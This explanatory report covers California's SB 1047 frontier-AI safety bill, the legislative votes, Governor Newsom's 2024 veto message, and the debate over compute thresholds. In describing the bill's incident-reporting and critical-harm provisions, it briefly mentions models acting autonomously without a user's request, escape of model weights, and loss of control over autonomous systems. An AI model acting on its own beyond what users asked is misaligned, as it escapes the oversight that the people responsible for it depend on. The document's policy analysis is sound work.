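# Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing California's SB 1047

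## What was SB 1047, and how did it reach Newsom's desk?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put legal safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's design, and people have since disagreed about whether his objections were sound and whether they were his real reasons. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a successor, SB 53, focused on transparency.

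SB 1047 developed the ideas in an earlier bill, SB 294, into detailed statutory duties. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described SB 294 as a framework under which AI laboratories would test their most advanced models for safety risks, tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found, and face strong liability for foreseeable damage. Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, meaning that they backed it from outside the legislature while a legislator carried it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk; Economic Security California Action, which wanted to curb the power of large technology companies; and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group.

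When the legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill was meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and "automated crime". Legislative staff also considered larger risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The employees listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control over autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction".

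### The harm the bill aimed at

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), ties its main safety duties to one term, "critical harm". A model covered by the bill, or a derivative such as a modified copy, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be one of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
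- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct results in death, great bodily injury or property loss and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it;
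- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last item is open-ended, and the bill does not define "mass casualties", so courts would have had to interpret both. The exclusions are more precise. A developer would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm done by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. The bill was not about biased hiring tools, deepfakes or job losses, which take up much of the public argument about AI.

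### Which models it covered

SB 1047 classified models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and by the cost of that training. Until 2027, a "covered model" would have been one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have made a reasonable assessment of the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training started.

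The bill's rules for large computing clusters began at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. The bill's computing and cost thresholds are equivalent when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing gets cheaper than that, a model can pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the cost test excludes it.

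The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. A university group or start-up that spent less would have had none of those duties.

From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to set the compute thresholds by regulation and revise them every year. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, any similar thresholds in federal law, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. If the agency missed its deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. The agency could not change the dollar minimums, which the bill set and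 adjusted only for inflation, so no regulation could have extended the bill to a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and put into effect a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for possible later modifications to the model, and be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the Attorney General the full one on request, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review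 the protocol every year.

The shutdown requirement, popularly called the "kill switch", meant halting the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. A company that had released its model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not have had to stop copies running on other people's machines. Defenders of open-source AI had been concerned about such copies, and MultiState reported in *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* that amendments in June addressed the issue. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

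Before releasing a model, or using it for anything much beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Much of the bill concerned procedure and paperwork, but its strictest provision barred the developer from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

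"Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It does not require preventing every harm. Under the bill, courts would have had to consider four factors, none decisive on its own: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

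After releasing a model, developers would still have needed an outside audit of their compliance each year from 2026, and an annual statement to the Attorney General signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies operating large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model.

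Under the bill's whistleblower provisions, a developer could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The provisions protected reports of such a risk even when the model was too small for the bill's other rules to cover. They also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

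### Who would have enforced it

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing for damages, a court order or civil penalties. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

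A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed a majority of the board, five members, subject to Senate confirmation. These were one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members each. The bill also provided for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature later provided the money.

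### What changed in August 2024

The bill that reached Newsom was milder than the version the Assembly was considering in July. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with amendments that responded to complaints from industry, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the nonprofit newsroom's legislative database, show the old and new wording side by side.

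| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division with power to charge fees, under a five-member board | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General |
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
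| Bar on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" |
| Main civil penalties | Available without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost floor | $10 million floor, beyond any agency's power to change |
| Annual outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Removing the Frontier Model Division changed the bill's structure the most, since the bill would no longer have created a dedicated AI regulator with its own staff and fees. For companies, the most important change was to the penalties. Calvin wrote that developers could now face civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat. This slightly overstates the change, because the final text kept separate penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers and still let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance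 before any harm occurred.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Audits would have started two years earlier, auditors would have had to follow binding rules, and companies would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version required them to send only to the state.

### The votes

For months the bill met almost no resistance. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) records three Senate committee votes with none opposed, followed by a 32–1 vote on the Senate floor on 21 May. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where the privacy committee approved the bill 8–0 in June, the judiciary committee 9–1 in July, and the Appropriations Committee 11–3 in August.

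On 28 August the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Fifteen of the 79 sitting members cast no vote, which in Sacramento can be a quiet way of declining to support a bill. Because the Assembly had amended the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Nearly all senators had backed the bill in May, but they were now divided, even though the August text required less of developers.

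The official votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, but some sources give different Assembly counts. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), reported 41–9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, reported 49–15. Members can add or change votes after the first tally, which probably explains the differences.

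### How a veto works

The bill went to Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September. Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, as printed in Justia's *California Constitution*, gave him until the end of the month to sign it or return it with his objections to the Senate, where it had started. If he did neither, the bill would become law. He could not strike out only the parts he disliked, because a California governor may do that only with spending items. The constitution sets no standard for what the objections must contain. Newsom returned the bill on 29 September, one day before the deadline.

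Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house's full membership, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as no votes. SB 1047's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short.

The legislature was unlikely to override a veto even when a bill had passed with the two-thirds majority an override requires. CalMatters (2024) found that Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills the legislature sent him that year, and that 170 of the 189 had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. The last successful override was in 1979. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley and two other California universities, said this was partly because legislators are protecting themselves. A governor who has been overridden tends to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted for the override. Wiener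 said that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen", speaking about another of his bills that Newsom had vetoed.

Legislators had little time to override the veto. The lobbyist Chris Micheli's *Considering Vetoed Bills in California* (2024) explained that they normally have 60 days to reconsider a vetoed bill, but that the two-year session was due to end on 30 November. They were already in recess and would have had to call themselves back to Sacramento. They held no override vote, and the legislators who took their seats on 2 December could not revive the bill.

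## What reasons did the veto message give?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three reasons for rejecting the bill. He argued that it selected models by their cost and training compute, imposed duties regardless of how a model was used, and was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast that was changing. He also accepted much of the case for the bill.

Newsom began by describing SB 1047 as a set of safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a Board of Frontier Models "to oversee the development of these models". That description fits the earlier draft, which included a Frontier Model Division, better than the final bill, which gave the Board a narrower role. Before the veto, Kohler (2024) noted in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, that the amended bill gave oversight and enforcement to the Attorney General.

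Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and praised other bills that responded to "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes and workplace disruption. He credited SB 1047 with drawing attention to "threats that could emerge". Before making any argument, he had therefore distinguished bills about present risks from a bill about possible ones. He blurred this distinction by including threats to critical infrastructure, one of SB 1047's main subjects, in his list of current risks.

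### Size as the test

Newsom presented the debate as a choice between thresholds based on cost and computation and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 combined the two. Cost and compute determined which developers had to test their models, and the risk of critical harm determined whether they could release them. His argument against the thresholds runs as follows:

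1. SB 1047 would regulate only the most expensive, large-scale models.
2. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.
3. The bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security" about a technology the state had not brought under control.
4. So the bill should not become law.

The conclusion follows only if a partial rule is worse than none. A law on the largest models leaves smaller ones as unregulated as before, so that gap justifies a veto only if the false reassurance, perhaps by making legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem, would do more harm than the bill's protections would prevent. Newsom neither stated nor defended this premise, although he could not amend the bill and so had to choose between a partial rule and none.

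He also mentioned the "potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. Read literally, his sentence attributes the lost innovation to the small models, but he presumably meant the bill. This suggests another argument for the veto, that the bill would add little safety, because it missed some dangerous models, and would hold back some innovation. That argument doesn't depend on what the public would believe, but it does require weighing the added safety against the lost innovation, and Newsom offered no estimate of either.

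### The setting in which a system works

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He assumed that risk depends mainly on what people use a system for. If so, a rule that ignores use will burden harmless activities and miss harmful ones.

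In news coverage, the reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana gave examples that the message lacked. They explained that smaller models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while bigger ones may do low-risk work such as customer service. The blogger thezvi quoted their account in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* and replied that the bill restricted only whether a developer could release a model, not the model's functions. Once the model was out, he wrote, the developer was "in the clear".

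That reply is right about functions but overstates how much freedom a developer would have had. Audits, incident reports and yearly reviews would have continued after release, but none of them applied to a particular function. A company that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no extra duty, and it would have had the developer's duties only if it had developed the model. Newsom's phrase is fairer as a description of the developer's position, because a developer would have owed the same duties even if every customer used its model for trivial tasks.

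The unstated premise is that the state could find the dangerous uses and regulate them separately. That is easier to imagine for a hospital's diagnostic software than for someone secretly using a general-purpose model to design a weapon. Opponents of the bill had already pressed the same distinction in a coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which identified the bill's fundamental problem as regulating "model development instead of misuse".

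### The missing evidence

Newsom's last objection was that Californians should not have to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but the context suggests it means evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly their abilities are changing. He argued that safety rules should rest on such evidence, and that because SB 1047 did not, the state should wait for rules that did.

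Two further assumptions connect those steps. One is that the bill's drafters lacked adequate evidence or disregarded it. The other is that waiting for better evidence would be less dangerous than passing a law and revising it later. Newsom did not identify any provision that the evidence failed to support, whether the 10^26 threshold, the list of critical harms or the bar on release. This made his objection hard to answer and left legislators unsure how much evidence would satisfy him.

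Newsom named work he considered properly grounded, including guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The bill the California Legislature passed would have required developers to consider guidance from both bodies, and the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. Annual revisions to the compute thresholds would also have had to reflect "technological developments" and "scientific literature". Newsom wrote that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself", but he did not mention these provisions or explain why they were not enough. He could have argued that they allowed too little updating, since regulators could not have changed the basic duties, and the $100 million minimum would have been adjusted only for inflation.

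Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had already made a more specific version of the objection in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that nobody yet had standardised tests that could show with confidence that a model could cause critical harm, and that the bill based liability on guidance that did not exist. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, wrote that the bill's core still lacked a "sound evidentiary basis", and sent Newsom a copy (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

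Some of Lofgren's wording reappears in the veto message. She supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words about the federal guidance. Both also wrote "still in its infancy", but Lofgren was describing the science of AI safety and Newsom the technology. Immature safety science is a reason to worry that a law may demand tests nobody knows how to run, while immature technology is a reason to make the law easy to change. The shared wording suggests that whoever drafted the message had read her letter, though both could have drawn on stock phrases.

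### What Newsom conceded

Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", which was also the bill's central requirement. He wanted "proactive guardrails" and severe, clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". "Bad actors" could mean criminals who misuse AI, careless developers, or both, so the phrase does not show whether he accepted the bill's penalties. He also rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role where national security was concerned.

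Kohler had identified three questions that divided the bill's supporters and opponents: whether frontier models might pose catastrophic risks, whether the federal government was likely to act in time, and whether regulating misuse would be a better approach. Newsom largely sided with the supporters on catastrophic risks. He also moved towards them on federal action, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He sided with the opponents on regulating misuse.

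Some who welcomed the veto did not make the same concessions as Newsom. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren praised his decision and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue. Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* that OpenAI looked forward to working with Newsom on "well-defined areas" such as deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy. Newsom had just promised further action on the bill's critical harms, which did not include any of those areas.

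### Too little and too much

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that, according to the veto message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true if size is a poor guide to risk, because a rule based on size will then cover some harmless activities and miss some harmful ones. The table compares the reach of SB 1047's main duties with that of the approach Newsom seemed to prefer.

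| Model and use | SB 1047 | A rule based on use |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, high-risk use | Covered | Covered |
| Large model, basic function | Covered | Exempt |
| Small model, high-risk use | Exempt | Covered |
| Small model, basic function | Exempt | Exempt |

The two middle rows show that Newsom's complaints about size and use are compatible, but they are harder to reconcile with his concern for innovation. A rule that covered small models in high-risk uses would reach start-ups and university laboratories, which SB 1047's cost threshold largely spared. According to Axios, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, nevertheless thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom thezvi quoted, observed that Newsom had criticised in his letter the exemption that protected small companies. Newsom could have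 answered that a use-based rule would exempt most of what small companies do, but he did not say how such a rule would work.

Newsom's urgency is also in tension with his demand for evidence. He did not contradict himself, since a state can refuse to wait for a catastrophe and still wait for a study. But he set no deadline for the study and proposed no interim protection against the harms the bill addressed. He also did not meet the standard he set for the legislature, because he cited no evidence for his prediction that small models "may emerge" as more dangerous.

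### What he left out

The message does not mention audits, the kill switch, open-weight models or developers' liability for harm, apart from the general reference to "bad actors". It also does not mention the whistleblower protections or CalCompute, both of which even Lofgren supported.

These subjects had dominated the public argument. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had attacked the bill on 6 August in a Fortune commentary, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). She argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse, and that a kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone else could turn off. She objected to its "arbitrary threshold" only later. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, with 228 signatories, also put harm to open-source development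 first. When the veto came, Michigan Public (2024) described the bill in terms of liability and the kill switch, and *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) emphasised the same two points.

Newsom may have thought that the amendments on shutdown and penalties had dealt with some of these complaints. That cannot explain why he didn't mention audits, because the August amendments had made the audit rules stricter. A legislator drafting a replacement bill could not tell from the message whether Newsom would accept mandatory audits, a shutdown requirement or penalties for developers.

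### The same-day announcement and Wiener's response

The governor's office issued a press release with the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which quoted one passage from the message, the complaint about high-risk settings and basic functions. It described the bill as falling short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution". It also named three experts who would help develop "workable guardrails": Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing society magazine *Communications of the ACM*, counted both Li and Chayes among the bill's opponents.

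Newsom asked his advisers to produce the trajectory analysis he had found missing, but the announcement limited it to "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". He had just faulted SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, which are much the same group. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the advisers' final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the following June.

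Newsom also signed SB 896 that day, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. This covered some of the dangers SB 1047 addressed, but put no safety duties on model developers. According to the announcement, he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous month. Most dealt with particular uses or harms, such as deepfakes and medical communications, but AB 2013 required developers to publish information about their training data, with only narrow exceptions based on use. He was therefore willing to regulate developers directly, at least by requiring disclosure.

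In his response, Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped write it. Their involvement does not show what evidence supported the bill's thresholds or tests. Wiener was more concrete in an interview with KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, where he said that people were already trying to cause the harms in question and that the issue was whether AI would make it easier for them.

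Wiener also said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". Courthouse News reported in *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* that Newsom vetoed another technology bill that week, AB 2286 on driverless trucks, and wrote that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments". He mentioned no such offer in the SB 1047 message. Wiener nonetheless welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them, and said he looked forward to working with the new expert group in the next legislative session.

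## Was Newsom right to object to thresholds based on computing power and cost?

Events have partly supported Newsom's objection to the thresholds. By the end of 2026 at least one leading company, Anthropic, was training some of the world's most capable AI models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 1047's original definition would not have covered them. But these were general-purpose models from a large developer, whereas Newsom had warned about "smaller, specialized models". It is also doubtful that the defect justified a veto, since the legislature could have corrected it later.

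### Why lawmakers count operations

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the training data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrated the scale in *Training Compute Thresholds* with Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a developer would need about 10,000 A100s to perform 10^26 operations in a year.

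SB 1047's threshold for computing power had precedents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they secured it and what their safety tests had found. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

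Heim and Koessler, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the most thorough case for such thresholds. They relied on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more compute. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and come to depend on them more. None of these links is exact, and Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

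A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which matters for duties such as protecting a model from theft, because someone could steal the model before anyone has tested it. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Evading the threshold is difficult, since a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. And because large training runs cost tens of millions of dollars, a high threshold leaves out start-ups and university laboratories.

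For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommended compute as an "initial filter". They compared it to the EU's rules for very large online platforms, which apply from 45 million monthly users. Regulators use that number to decide which platforms to examine, not to judge whether a platform is dangerous. They argued that such a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, and that closer study of the model should determine the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advised governments not to use compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

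SB 1047 also filtered models by size before assessing their risk, but it relied on the filter more heavily than Heim and Koessler advised. Developers of every covered model had to provide a shutdown capability, undergo yearly audits and submit signed statements, and the final text had no exemption for a model that proved harmless in tests. Heim and Koessler accepted a few precautions triggered by compute alone, but wanted developers to be able to drop them if they proved unnecessary. Criticizing the bill for relying too heavily on the filter would have been more precise than contrasting size with "actual risks", as Newsom did.

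*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that requiring developers to register large models with the government does little harm even if the threshold is badly chosen, while rules that block a release need careful weighing of costs and benefits, and criteria that can change. It still concluded that cost and compute "may be the only tenable proxy available" until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

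Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied directly to Newsom, defending thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. There is good reason to think so, because without some measure of size, a law based on actual risk must either require every developer to test its models or have an official choose which models to test. The first option would be expensive for the start-ups Newsom wanted to protect, and under the second they would struggle to predict whether their models would be chosen.

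### The case against a fixed number

Two months before the veto, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It concluded that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers were getting more capability from each operation by cleaning their training data and refining models after the main training run, so compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model could do.

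Hooker's most striking evidence came from a public leaderboard of open models, where Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, with 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

Comparing parameter counts exaggerates the point, however, because a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, while Falcon 180B's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama, the better model, had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used roughly a fifth of its compute. That still supports Hooker, but less strongly. Both models were also so far below 10^26 operations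 that the comparison is little evidence about the threshold itself.

Hooker's complaint about the choice of number is harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Some harms that do grow with scale, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, already appeared in far smaller models. In July 2024, no model in public use met the 10^26 threshold. Legislators were therefore betting that larger models would bring new dangers, although researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

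Heim and Koessler agreed that nobody knew the right number, but they disagreed with Hooker about how much that mattered and wrote that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. An imprecise filter can still be useful if regulators adjust it as they learn. The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast the link between compute and capability weakens. Heim and Koessler expected gradual change, while Hooker thought the link was already shifting too quickly for any fixed number to work.

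### How a cheaper chip could free a model from the bill

SB 1047's cost test created a further weakness, which neither work discussed. To see how large it was, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the bill passed. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

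At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with just over 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so the bill would have covered it. At a price below about $1.44, the cost would fall under $100 million and the bill would not have covered the same model, even though its abilities would be unchanged. Chip rental prices would therefore have helped determine which models the state regulated.

By some estimates, the cost test would already have exempted a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour, a price they called "rather optimistic". At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million.

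They also cited evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of the $139 million run would have fallen below the bill's cost threshold in about a year. By January 2027, when the state could first have revised the compute threshold, the same run would have cost about $66 million, and a developer could have used 1.5 × 10^26 operations without exceeding the cost threshold.

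Legislators understandably included a dollar minimum, because as computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold alone covers more developers, including ones with little money for compliance. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and their median forecast for 10^26 was 81. The minimum would have reduced the number of models covered. But it was based on what a developer spent on one model, not what the developer could afford, so a company with billions of dollars would have had the same exemption as a university laboratory.

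### The same ability for less compute

While cheaper chips let developers use more compute without being covered, better training methods reduced the compute needed for any given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that required 10^26 operations in September 2024 would have required about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, which would cost about $4 million at the chip speed and $2 price used above. The compute required would have fallen below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

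The sixfold figure is an average, and progress on a particular dangerous ability could be slower. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, after two years the developer would need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the bill's threshold.

Defenders of the bill could reasonably reply in 2024 that large companies benefit from better methods too, and that if they keep using more compute than everyone else, they will reach each new ability first. A fixed threshold would then cover the first models to pose a danger. It would miss the cheaper imitations that follow, but by then regulators would know more about the danger.

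That reply holds only if the leading models stay above the threshold, and in 2026 many of them did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic had clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Another commenter pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of the models. SB 1047 might therefore have covered Anthropic's largest models and missed most of the others.

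Policymakers had been using different numbers. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations as a burden on smaller developers. He considered it about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For most of the year's Claude models, the gap was less than tenfold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. This shows how badly people without access to compute records can misjudge where to put a threshold, but it does not refute Heim and Koessler's claim that a cloud company can verify a customer's compute.

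Developers can also make a model more capable with little extra training compute. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and avoids repeating most of the work that went into the stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed distillation among the ways to stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. It also noted that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training.

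SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning better than with distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's outputs. The bill's duties took account of modified copies of a covered model, but such a model is not a copy. The main duties would probably not have applied to a distilled model unless it met the compute and cost tests on its own.

A model can also often solve harder problems if it uses more compute when it runs, either to reason at length or to produce many answers and select the best. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model built to reason at length, on 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that this extra compute could make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as those trained above it.

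According to the same work, however, it is doubtful that anyone could simply give a model of GPT-4's ability 100,000 times its usual running compute and make good use of it, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. The expense also recurs with every task. But a regulator cannot easily add running compute to the threshold, since the total would depend on how each customer used the model. Newsom's complaint about size overlaps here with his complaint that the bill did not account for how models are used.

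### Were small, specialised models the danger?

The best support for Newsom's prediction comes from biology. Biden's executive order, issued nearly a year before the veto, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. That was a thousandth of its general threshold, so federal officials had already recognised that one number would not fit every kind of model. SB 1047 had no separate threshold for such models, even though biological weapons were among the harms it aimed to prevent.

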